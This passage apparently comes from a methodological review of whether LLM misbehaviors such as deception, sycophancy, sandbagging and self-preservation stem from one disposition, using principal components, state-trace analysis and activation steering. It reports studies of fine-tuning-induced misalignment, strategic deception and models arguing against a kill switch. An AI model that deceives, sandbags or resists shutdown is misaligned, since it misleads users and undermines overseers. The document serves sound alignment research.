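If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.36, or 0.54. Gaps that would be rare with perfect measures become common, and most of them are noise. Bates and colleagues warn that a low correlation may mean that two abilities are independent or that one of the tests is unreliable, and that an unreliable test will lead researchers to find many false dissociations.

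An LLM judge's errors lower a correlation only if its error rate varies across models. If a judge misses half of every model's lies, each measured rise in deception is half its true size, and the correlation with sycophancy does not change. If it misses a quarter of one model's lies and three quarters of another's, the correlation will usually fall. A judge's average accuracy alone therefore does not show how much its errors have weakened a correlation.

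### Eight behaviors, mostly one component

Domingues and colleagues measured how much the eight behaviors in EMERGE move together. Each of their 104 fine-tuned models has a profile of eight shifts. They first subtracted each dataset's average profile, which left mainly the differences between models trained on the same data. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the eight shifts that captures the most variation, then a second that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

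The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variation, and all eight behaviors contributed to it in the same direction. The researchers calculated an effective dimensionality, which would be 1 if the behaviors moved in perfect agreement and 8 if they were unrelated and varied equally. The result was 1.63, or 1.67 when they used raw differences instead of headroom-normalized shifts. When they shuffled the behavior labels to destroy any real relationship, the effective dimensionality averaged 7.38.

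The second component accounted for 9.8% of the variation and consisted mostly of deception. The third accounted for 4.1% and consisted mostly of CBRN. These two behaviors also had the weakest rank correlations with a model's average shift, at 0.59 for CBRN and 0.65 for deception. The correlations for the other behaviors were between 0.74 and 0.92.

Deception and CBRN are also the two behaviors on which the judges agreed least with the human labels. If judge agreement were unrelated to the components, the same two behaviors would come last on both lists only one time in 28, so judging errors may be making deception and CBRN look more separate than they are. The evidence is inconclusive because the agreement figures come from so few answers that the order of the behaviors is uncertain, and because nobody has shown that the judges' errors vary between models in a way that would weaken a correlation.

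There are also other explanations. CBRN hardly moved in any model, with a largest average shift of 0.176, so even small errors would be large compared with the real differences. Deception started from much higher base rates than the other behaviors, and a single disposition can produce a second component when response curves bend in different places. In the worked example, the deception and sycophancy curves have difficulties of 1 and 5. Five models with dispositions of −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 would have deception rates of 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and nearly 100%, and sycophancy rates of 0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. Even with no noise and only one disposition, the correlation between these rates is 0.74, and a second component accounts for 13% of the variation. This happens because principal component analysis fits straight-line relationships, so a bend appears as an additional dimension.

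The large first component is also questionable because the 104 profiles come from only eight original models, two of which are extreme. Ministral-3-14B shifted a great deal on almost every behavior, and Qwen3.8-27B did not shift on any. Across the eight models' average shifts, the correlation between deception and sycophancy is 0.45. Without those two models it is −0.52, although six models are too few to distinguish that from zero. The correlation between hallucination and discrimination only falls from 0.99 to 0.97. The evidence for a shared component is therefore much better for hallucination and discrimination than for deception and sycophancy, where it depends on the two extreme models.

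Those two models may differ mainly in how strongly the training affected them. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's network. Training that has little effect on a model will barely change any of the eight behaviors, whether they come from one disposition or from eight. Differences in how strongly training affects each model can therefore produce a large first component by themselves.

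### A general factor among released models

Petrova and Burden looked for a common component in released models, without fine-tuning them further. They tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios, many of which put the model under increasing pressure over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each response from 1 (worst behavior) to 5 (best). They then averaged the scores for each of 37 behaviors and looked for components across the models.

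The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variation and the second for 7.8%. Only the first was larger than random data would be likely to produce. The correlations between pairs of behaviors averaged 0.54, and 95.3% of them were positive. Petrova and Burden compare the first component to the general factor in human intelligence testing, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

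A behavior's loading is its correlation with the component. Strategic deception had a loading of 0.963 and sycophancy 0.885, so models that did well on one usually did well on the other. Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and self-preservation correlated only weakly with the component, with loadings of 0.232 and −0.113.

Restricted range is a likely reason for sandbagging's low loading. The average score was 4.83 out of 5, so the models had little room to differ, and small errors could hide any differences. For example, if the errors in the models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, the reliability is 0.95, and a true loading of 0.9 will appear as 0.88. With the same errors but a true standard deviation of only 0.15, the reliability is 0.36, and the same true loading will appear as 0.54.

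The other behaviors mostly fit this explanation. The four that Petrova and Burden list as easiest have average scores above 4.5, a gap of at most one point between the best and worst models, and loadings between 0.365 and 0.663. Five of the six listed as hardest have loadings of at least 0.80. The exception is resistance to prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Its loading is 0.493 although its scores ranged from 1.80 to 4.76, so restricted range cannot explain the low loading.

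It is unclear whether restricted range also explains the self-preservation result, because the paper's tables omit both the average and the spread of those scores. The direction of the result is also unclear. In the scoring example for this behavior, a model gets a 5 for supporting a kill switch and a 1 for arguing against it. A negative loading should then mean that models with better behavior overall did slightly worse on self-preservation. Petrova and Burden instead conclude that those models showed less self-preservation, which would follow only if higher scores meant more of it. In that case, self-preservation would not be an exception to the general factor.

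The correlation of −0.113 may not need explaining, because with 24 models its 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30. The interval for sandbagging, from about −0.19 to 0.58, also includes zero. Models from the same developer tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### How a general factor can be false

Errors that vary independently make behaviors look more separate than they are. Errors and influences that all the behaviors share do the opposite.

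The judge may itself make scores for different behaviors correlate. For example, a model's careful tone may raise the judge's scores for honesty, privacy and everything else. Petrova and Burden compared the judge's scores with human ratings of 50 transcripts and found a correlation of 0.84. But the judge and the human raters often gave different reasons for their scores, and their agreement about which specific failures had occurred was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. We would expect this if the judge scored transcripts on a general impression and then generated reasons, although vague criteria could also explain it.

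Scores from two other judges, one from OpenAI and one from Google, correlated with the main judge's scores at 0.77 and 0.72, and the researchers found almost no sign that Claude favored Claude models. These checks make a bias peculiar to one judge less likely, but the same tone could sway all three. Having one judge score half the behaviors and a different judge score the other half would partly address this, because a correlation between behaviors from different halves could not come from one judge's quirks.

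Capability is a second source of correlation between the behaviors. Petrova and Burden had an independent capability index for 19 of the models, and it correlated at 0.72 with the general factor, so capability accounts for about half of the factor's variation. If two behaviors each correlated at 0.72 with capability and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.72², or 0.52, which is close to the average of 0.54 that the researchers found. Capability cannot easily explain the strongest relationships, though. Manipulation resistance and strategic deception correlated at 0.934, and capability would need a correlation of about 0.97 with both to produce that alone.

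Developers' choices are a third possible reason that misaligned behaviors vary together across models. As Petrova and Burden acknowledge, a company that trains hard against one misaligned behavior probably trains hard against the others. Sycophancy and deception could then both become rarer in its models even if they share no mechanism.

A large first component is weak evidence for a single disposition, and a small second component is weak evidence for another, because both depend on the choice of models, the range of scores and the judge's errors. A better test would not depend on the shape of the response curves and would define exactly which results a single disposition rules out.

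### State-trace analysis

Donald Bamber introduced such a test, state-trace analysis, in 1979. The researcher plots one behavior's rate against another's, with one point for each model. If a single disposition determines both rates, and each rate rises with that disposition along a curve that is the same for every model, then no model can have a higher rate than another on one behavior and a lower rate on the other. The points must therefore climb from the lower left to the upper right, though the path can bend or run flat. The rule that one disposition cannot produce crossing scores is the same idea applied to two points.

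Ashby and Bamber proved the converse, that a single quantity can always explain the data if no two points cross. One such quantity is the sum of each model's two rates, *t*. When no pair crosses, a model with a higher *t* never has a lower rate of either behavior, so each rate can be drawn as a curve that never falls as *t* rises.

Once two points cross, no definition of *t* works, because each behavior would require a different model to have the higher *t*.

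Unlike principal component analysis, this test is unaffected by bends in the curves. The five models in the example above had a correlation of only 0.74, but they rank in the same order on both behaviors, so the test correctly indicates one disposition.

Because of this result, only crossings in the test count as evidence against a single disposition. A single dissociation is a flat stretch of the path, which one disposition can produce. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* likewise describes ordinary dissociations as neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring several dimensions, and adds that many of them "disappear" under state-trace analysis. Ashby and Bamber object to the word "disappear" because, in their view, points on a single rising path do not show whether a single dissociation is present. The dissociation is still there, but it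 is no longer evidence that a second quantity is needed.

Crossings also don't rule out a single underlying quantity if we do not know whether each rate rises or falls with it. Suppose some quantity makes models deceive more and flatter less. Every pair of models would then cross, although only one quantity varied. Dunn and Kirsner's test for what they call a reversed association avoids this problem. It requires at least three points, with both rates changing in the same direction between one pair and in opposite directions between another. A single quantity cannot produce this pattern if each rate only rises or only falls as the quantity increases.

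*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* argues that the extra point adds nothing when the direction of both measures is known, because a double dissociation is then enough. This would apply if models differed in a disposition to misbehave, which should raise every misaligned behavior. The extra point is useful because models may differ in some other quantity instead.

A reversed association can have a mundane cause. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* notes that it means either that two or more underlying variables are needed or that the curves were wrongly assumed to rise or fall consistently.

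### Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B

The results for two of the EMERGE models look like a clear double dissociation. Fine-tuning raised deception more in Gemma-3-4B than in Qwen3-8B, but it raised sycophancy in Qwen3-8B and hardly at all in Gemma-3-4B. The post-fine-tuning rates below are the base rates plus the average rises that Domingues and colleagues report, and the log-odds differences are calculated from those rates.

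| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deception before and after | 0.407, 0.752 | 0.564, 0.742 |
| Headroom-normalized shift (95% interval) | 0.583 (0.569 to 0.597) | 0.408 (0.394 to 0.422) |
| Log-odds difference | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy before and after | 0.478, 0.484 | 0.257, 0.424 |
| Headroom-normalized shift (95% interval) | 0.005 (−0.025 to 0.058) | 0.223 (0.221 to 0.262) |
| Log-odds difference | 0.02 | 0.76 |

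The reversal is far larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test items, since the two models' intervals are far from overlapping. It also appears on every scale. In percentage points, for example, deception rose by 34.5 in Gemma and 17.8 in Qwen, while sycophancy rose by 0.6 in Gemma and 16.7 in Qwen.

The reversal between these models does not rule out a single disposition, because state-trace analysis applies to rates and the figures that reverse are changes in rates. After fine-tuning, Gemma-3-4B both deceives and flatters slightly more often than Qwen3-8B, so the models rank in the same order on both behaviors. Their shifts differ because the two models had different rates before fine-tuning.

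Before fine-tuning, Gemma-3-4B deceived less often than Qwen3-8B (0.407 versus 0.564) but flattered more often (0.478 versus 0.257). With roughly 350 test items per behavior, these gaps would be about four and six standard errors even if the ten answers to each item counted as one. If a single disposition drove both behaviors, and each behavior rose with it along the same curve in both models, this reversal could not occur.

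This crossing occurs in 23 of the 28 pairs among the eight original models, meaning that the model with the higher deception rate had the lower sycophancy rate. Gemma-4-31B had the highest deception rate and the lowest sycophancy rate, while the two Gemma-3 models had the lowest deception rates and the highest sycophancy rates. A single quantity that raises deception and lowers sycophancy would therefore fit most of the data. Capability is a candidate, since a more capable model might be better at lying under pressure from a prompt and less likely to abandon a correct answer.

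That quantity cannot also explain what fine-tuning did. Three points are enough to show this:

| | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, original | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.564 | 0.257 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.742 | 0.424 |

As deception increases from row to row, sycophancy first falls and then rises, a pattern called a reversed association. If the response curves are monotonic and the same in both models, at least two quantities must vary.

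This conclusion is weaker than it may seem. Google and Alibaba built these models separately, so hardly anyone would expect them to differ in only one respect. Fine-tuning could still act on a single disposition in each model, on top of existing differences. Both behaviors rose in each model, and a single disposition can always produce that pattern.

We also can't infer what the quantities are from how many there are. Ashby and Bamber give the example of a cannon. The height, distance and duration of a shot depend on two quantities, so the state-trace plot is two-dimensional. But one observer may see a single process governed by Newton's laws. A second may see two processes, because the gunpowder sets the ball's speed and the barrel sets its direction. A third may also see two, but divide the flight into vertical and horizontal motion. Likewise, the two quantities behind deception and sycophancy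 could be two misaligned dispositions, or one disposition and factual knowledge.

### What the reversal in shifts adds

The reversal in shifts does count against a single disposition if we assume more about the curves. We assume that they are logistic and run from 0 to 1, and that each behavior's curve is equally steep in both models. Prompt difficulties may differ freely, even between models, which allows for the different starting points. The rise in a behavior's log-odds is then its steepness times the rise in the disposition. Deception rose more in Gemma-3-4B and sycophancy rose more in Qwen3-8B, so a single disposition would have to rise more in each model than in the other, which is impossible.

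This argument does not require deception and sycophancy to have equally steep curves, which is an advantage over comparing two behaviors in one model. But it has several weak points, and the contradiction disappears if either comparison fails.

Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each dataset. Averaging over datasets offers some protection against chance variation between runs. If repeated runs on one dataset gave sycophancy and deception shifts with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the variation were independent across datasets, both gaps between the models would still exceed four standard errors. But the researchers used a single random seed, which might have affected the results on several datasets in the same way.

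The judges agreed poorly with a person about deception. The true rise in deception could have been equal in the two models if Youden's J were about 1.9 times as high for Gemma-3-4B's answers as for Qwen3-8B's. This is possible, since Fiedler found a fourfold difference between two models with the same judge on a different task. The difference in sycophancy is harder to explain by differences in judge accuracy, because the judges would have to be almost unable to recognize sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B's answers.

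Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 percentage points on the capability tests, while Qwen3-8B gained 1.0. Some of Gemma's additional deception may therefore be false statements caused by lost knowledge. But lost knowledge should also make a model more likely to accept a user's wrong answer, and Gemma's sycophancy barely changed. Qwen3-8B kept its capability, but the coherence filter removed more of its answers than of Gemma's.

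**Curves that differ between models** are the most serious problem. Gemma-3-4B may have given in to nearly every "are you sure?" prompt before fine-tuning. Those prompts make up a third of the test items, and its sycophancy rate on them would have been so close to the ceiling that a growing disposition could not have raised it much. They might also explain the crossing between the original models, since they could be the only reason Gemma's sycophancy rate was so high.

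Gemma-4-31B provides a crossing that is less exposed to some of these problems. It deceived more and flattered less than both smaller models before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, its deception rate was 0.826 and its sycophancy rate was 0.069. A single prompt set can't easily explain the gap in sycophancy, because even rates of zero on the "are you sure?" prompts and 24% on the others would leave Gemma-3-4B at about 16%. The crossing among the original models also doesn't depend on training runs or lost capability, since those models had not been fine-tuned, but it still depends on the judges and on the curves being the same in different models.

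Comparing versions of one model avoids much of that last difficulty. EMERGE has thirteen fine-tuned versions of each original model and measures both deception and sycophancy for ten of them. Plotting those ten for Gemma-3-4B, using only test items they all share, would give 45 pairs that could cross. Since all ten start from the same model, differences in the original response curves could not explain a crossing, though training could still have changed the curves. With 45 pairs, some will cross by chance, so researchers should train several copies on each dataset and count a crossing only if it is larger than the differences between those copies and appears again in a new set of runs.

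## Checking the verdict by intervening inside the model

Even a comparison between versions of one model can mislead, because training may have changed how readily each behavior appears. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the weights fixed and changing the model's internal activity while it answers. If the change affects deception but not sycophancy, the two behaviors seem to depend on different things inside the model.

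Steering adds a direction to the activity. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, 4,096 per word or word fragment in Llama-3.1-8B. To find a direction for flattery, researchers average these lists over answers that flatter, do the same for answers that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. They then add the result while the model writes:

new activity = old activity + *α* × direction

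A positive strength *α* should make flattery more common, and a negative one should make it rarer. Researchers can also use ablation, deleting the part of the activity that lies along a direction or switching off an attention head, a component that carries information between words.

Selective effects seem like stronger evidence than differing rates because the researcher causes them. A steered model differs from its unsteered version only in the added direction, whereas two separate models can differ in many ways. If one direction changes only flattery and another changes only agreement, the researcher has produced a double dissociation.

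However, two behaviors that can be changed separately may still have a common cause. For example, a single disposition to please users could feed into one process that produces flattery and another that produces agreement. Steering one process would not affect the other, but fine-tuning that strengthened the disposition would increase both behaviors.

### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, steered three behaviors: sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise. Their main tests used arithmetic and simple facts. For example, a user might say they believe 18 − 12 is 5. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer.

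Their selectivity ratio divides the change in the target behavior by the largest change in either of the other two behaviors, counting any change below one percentage point as one point. The table lists both changes in percentage points, averaged over layers, with the target behavior first.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
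| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 and 1.0 | 8.7 and 0.4 | 9.3 and 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 and 1.5 | 4.1 and 0.2 | 3.9 and 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 and 0.6 | 7.6 and 2.2 | 38.8 and 7.9 |

Floor and ceiling effects could explain the apparent separation between the two kinds of agreement. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered models accepted almost no false claims and almost every true one. If a model had a single tendency to agree, strengthening it could then only add agreement with false claims, and weakening it could only remove agreement with true ones. The researchers strengthened sycophantic agreement and weakened genuine agreement in these tests, so a single tendency would have produced the same selective results.

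The evidence on praise has different problems. In Llama, steering praise changed another behavior by 7.9 points, more than the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement. The researchers also scored praise with a separate test, in which the model completed "you are" and a classifier rated the adjective. The classifier was 97.9% accurate, but a model could flatter more in its ordinary answers without choosing a warmer adjective on this test.

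A harder benchmark based on TruthfulQA gives a fairer test of agreement. Qwen3-30B's starting rate left room for both increases and decreases, and the researchers both strengthened and weakened each behavior. The log-odds changes can be calculated from their published rates.

| Direction and strength | Sycophantic agreement | Log-odds change | Genuine agreement | Log-odds change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
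| None | 49.8% | | 6.2% | |
| Sycophantic, −32 | 45.3% | −0.18 | 6.0% | −0.03 |
| Sycophantic, +32 | 52.7% | +0.12 | 6.3% | +0.02 |
| Genuine, −32 | 49.6% | −0.01 | 5.3% | −0.17 |
| Genuine, +32 | 50.7% | +0.04 | 9.1% | +0.42 |

The published selectivity ratios are 4.5 for the sycophantic direction and 2.9 for the genuine one. Each ratio equals the target behavior's change in percentage points, because the other behavior changed by less than one point. In log-odds, the ratios are roughly 5 and 12, which reverses their order.

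These rates are also better evidence of separate causes than the ratios are. At +32, the sycophantic direction produces more sycophantic agreement than the genuine direction does, but less genuine agreement. The rates cross again at −32. A single disposition with fixed, rising curves cannot produce such a crossing. This evidence is not proof, because one gap in each crossing is about three standard errors or more but the other is less than 1.5, assuming the 2,451 answers are independent. A paired analysis would be more precise, since the same questions appear in every condition.

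Vennemeyer and colleagues don't report a control that steers with random directions. The praise direction is a partial substitute, since steering with it at the same strengths changed sycophantic agreement by 0.2 points and didn't change genuine agreement. But they don't report its length, and a shorter direction would be a weaker intervention.

In a third test, which used multi-turn conversations, the selectivity ratio depended heavily on the measure. The sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, 13 times the effect of the genuine direction. It also raised the number of position changes by 0.14, only 1.4 times the effect of the genuine direction.

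### Factual and opinion sycophancy

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* applies the double dissociation, taken from Shallice, to two kinds of sycophancy. In each test conversation, the model has already corrected a false claim or declined to endorse an opinion. The user then objects, for example with "That's plain wrong", and the researchers record whether the model gives in.

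The researchers found a steering direction for each kind of sycophancy and tested both directions on both kinds. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the lowest and highest values of each sycophancy rate as the steering strength varied.

| Model and direction | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, factual | 68 | 82 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinion | 64 | 80 |
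| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 22 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 11 | 59 |

In Gemma, the directions for the two kinds of sycophancy are almost interchangeable. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.84. In Llama it is −0.11, and each kind of sycophancy responds most to its own direction.

Different base rates probably don't explain the Llama result. Before steering, Llama's rates were 34% for factual sycophancy and 44% for opinion sycophancy, so both could rise or fall. Gemma's rates were much further apart, at 74% and 26%, yet its two directions had similar effects. The researchers also matched the length of sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations, and used only steering strengths at which no more than 10% of answers fit neither category.

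Still, the double dissociation in Llama depends largely on the difference between 22 and 11 points for factual sycophancy. Each figure is the gap between the highest and lowest rates, so random variation alone tends to make it positive. The 11-point figure looks especially noisy, because a straight line through the rates explains only about half of their variation. The researchers also steered each direction at the layer where it most affected its own kind of sycophancy. This choice favors finding a dissociation, although the same rule produced none in Gemma.

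The judge could have affected the comparison too. One person agreed with its labels on 88% of a sample of 100, but the paper does not give separate figures for opinion and factual answers. Opinion answers were harder to classify. The judge put 707 of 3,000 unsteered Gemma opinion answers in neither category, compared with 24 of 3,000 factual ones.

The apparent unity in Gemma is also uncertain. A simple classifier given only the words of an answer detected sycophancy almost as well as one given the model's activity. Gemma may give in with the same apologetic phrases in both settings. If so, a direction for apologizing would transfer well between them even if the underlying causes differed.

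The paper also reports that steering Llama with both directions reduced sycophancy more than steering with one combined direction. The factual rate was 9% with both directions and 11% with the combined one, and the opinion rate was 7% and 14%. This may be useful in practice, but it is weak evidence of separate causes. Using both directions gave the researchers two strengths to adjust, so they tried more settings, and trying more settings usually turns up a lower minimum.

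### Directions that exist only in the sample

A steering experiment shows little if the direction is an accident of the data. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, show how easily that can happen. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and challenged their correct answers, and the models switched to a wrong answer 42% and 43% of the time, respectively. They then looked for a direction, just before the second answer, that separated cases where the model switched from cases where it kept its answer.

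They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a random case of giving in scores higher than a random case of holding firm. Guessing gives 0.5. In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, the score for Qwen was 0.81, which looks convincing. Their protocol then applied four checks:

- Find the direction on some questions and test it on others, because several cases from one question are nearly duplicates.
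- Shuffle the labels within each question and repeat the whole analysis, to see what score meaningless labels produce.
- Run the same analysis on something the model certainly represents, in this case whether the user has objected at all.
- Set a pass mark in advance. Theirs was an AUROC of 0.70 that also exceeded the shuffled average by two standard deviations.

On held-out questions, the pilot score fell to 0.53. With more data, the best scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, and both failed. The check on user objections scored 1.00 in both models, so the method can find a strong signal, but this easy case doesn't show how well it finds a moderate one. As planned, the researchers did no steering after the failure.

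An accidental direction can create a false dissociation. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If a researcher finds one direction for deception and another for sycophancy, and both are mostly noise, the behaviors will look unrelated even if they share a cause. Low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence of a dissociation until each direction has passed checks like these.

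The failure does not contradict the two steering studies, which tested their directions on held-out examples and used larger models. Those studies also measured activity at the end of the answer, after the model had given in or held firm. Aamir and Bin Adil measured it before the answer began, which is harder but comes closer to identifying a cause.

Their results also show how scoring can hide an effect. Checking whether a reply contained the correct answer understated the rate at which the models gave in, by 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama, because "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the correct answer, "Mars". Llama also withdrew its answer without choosing another in 8.2% of cases, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. If steering turned wrong answers into withdrawals, a test that counted only wrong answers would show less sycophancy.

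### Interventions that are too weak or in the wrong place

The selectivity ratio also depends on how strongly the researcher steers. In the worked example, if steering raises the single disposition from −1 to 1, deception rises about 25 times as much as sycophancy in percentage points. If steering raises it to 5, the ratio is 1.7, and at 7 it is 1.0. A researcher who tried only the weakest setting would wrongly report that the steering was highly selective for deception.

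Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found that real ratios can be just as unstable. He compared the effects of the same steering on a model in ordinary chat and as an agent with tools. In all five cases he could score, the agent effect was larger than the chat effect at some steering strengths and smaller at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. He recommends comparing the strength needed to produce half the full effect in each setting. Applied to two behaviors, this comparison would distinguish one that starts responding at a higher strength from one that never responds.

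The layer also matters. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a case where they knew two behaviors were linked. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about a fictional character who loves owls and acacia trees. Steering the model toward owls made it name the acacia as its favorite tree in up to 60% of answers. Two other pairs of behaviors reached 90% and 70%. The same steering had no such effect on a model that was not trained on the documents.

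Steering could bring out the first behavior in every answer, but the second appeared only at some layers and strengths. A researcher who tested only a setting where the second did not appear would have found a dissociation between behaviors that training had deliberately linked. The link also survived when Hahm and colleagues removed the part of the steering direction that overlapped with the second behavior's direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues had used a similar removal to support their claim of independence, but behaviors can evidently be linked without sharing a direction.

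Testing a link between two behaviors in only one direction is not enough either. One of the fictional characters explained science in the style of a rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. Fine-tuning a model on the rubber-duck style also made it discourage friendships, but fine-tuning on discouraging friendships did not produce the style.

Ablation can also be too weak. Nadaf removed a set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B throughout fine-tuning, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions only after training reduced misalignment by just 36%. A behavior that survives an ablation may therefore still depend on what the researcher removed.

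### Shared components with different functions

Researchers also make the opposite inference, from shared components to a shared cause. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. For each fine-tuned model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how strongly each moved the original model's activity toward a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models, whereas random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average.

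They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did this with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misalignment before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

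The selected heads clearly contribute to misalignment, but heads in the same location need not do the same thing. Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that removing the attention heads and other large components identified for one task reduced accuracy about as much as removing those identified for a different task. Such components may do general work that many tasks need.

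To address this objection, Haseeb and Tahir moved the output of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. On average, the transplants restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers, which suggests that the heads' functions are partly interchangeable between models. But the replacement and transplant tests used only nine prompts, and the fixed answers in the transplant test all came from the medical model.

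More importantly, the study measured only one overall misalignment rate. Its results suggest that different training data can act through some of the same attention heads, but not that deception and sycophancy depend on the same heads. Testing that would require replacing the heads and scoring each behavior separately. Even if this reduced both behaviors, the heads might only be passing on information that both need, such as what the user believes.

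### A procedure for intervening

1. Validate each direction on held-out questions, with shuffled labels and a positive control. Cosine similarity cannot replace a steering test. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered seven behaviors in four models and found that it only weakly predicted how steering one behavior affected another, with a rank correlation of 0.29. It did not predict the size of the effect at all.
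2. Choose prompts on which both behaviors can rise and fall, and use the same answer format for both. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports an average standardized steering effect of 4.9 with the original answer format and about zero with a reversed one.
3. Measure both behaviors over the full range of strengths and at several layers, along with coherence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that the expression of a trait typically rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, while coherence drops throughout.
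4. Steer both ways along each direction. In Raj's tests of open-ended answers, sycophancy rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering. Hallucination rose slightly with both, which looks more like general damage than a change in a disposition.
5. Compare the results with many random directions. A single one can mislead: in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured behavior by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses ten.
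6. Match the random directions on more than length. *SteerCheck* (2026) recommends matching how much they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. Raj did this and also tried directions made from shuffled labels. The real directions changed their target behaviors by 12 percentage points on average, while all the controls stayed near zero.
7. Match the two interventions on a common effect. Find the strength at which each direction brings deception to the same rate, say 50%, and compare sycophancy at those strengths.
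8. Check the judge against human labels on steered answers, separately for each behavior, since steering can change the style of an answer as well as its content.

The most useful step is to compare sycophancy at settings that produce the same rate of deception, because this assumes nothing about the response curves except that they are fixed and rising. If sycophancy differs, a single disposition cannot explain it under that assumption, as with two fine-tuned models that deceive equally often. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% sycophancy takes about 390 independent answers at each setting, and more to allow for error in matching deception. Neither of the sycophancy studies that used steering reports this comparison, but both varied the steering strength, so their existing data may be enough to make it.
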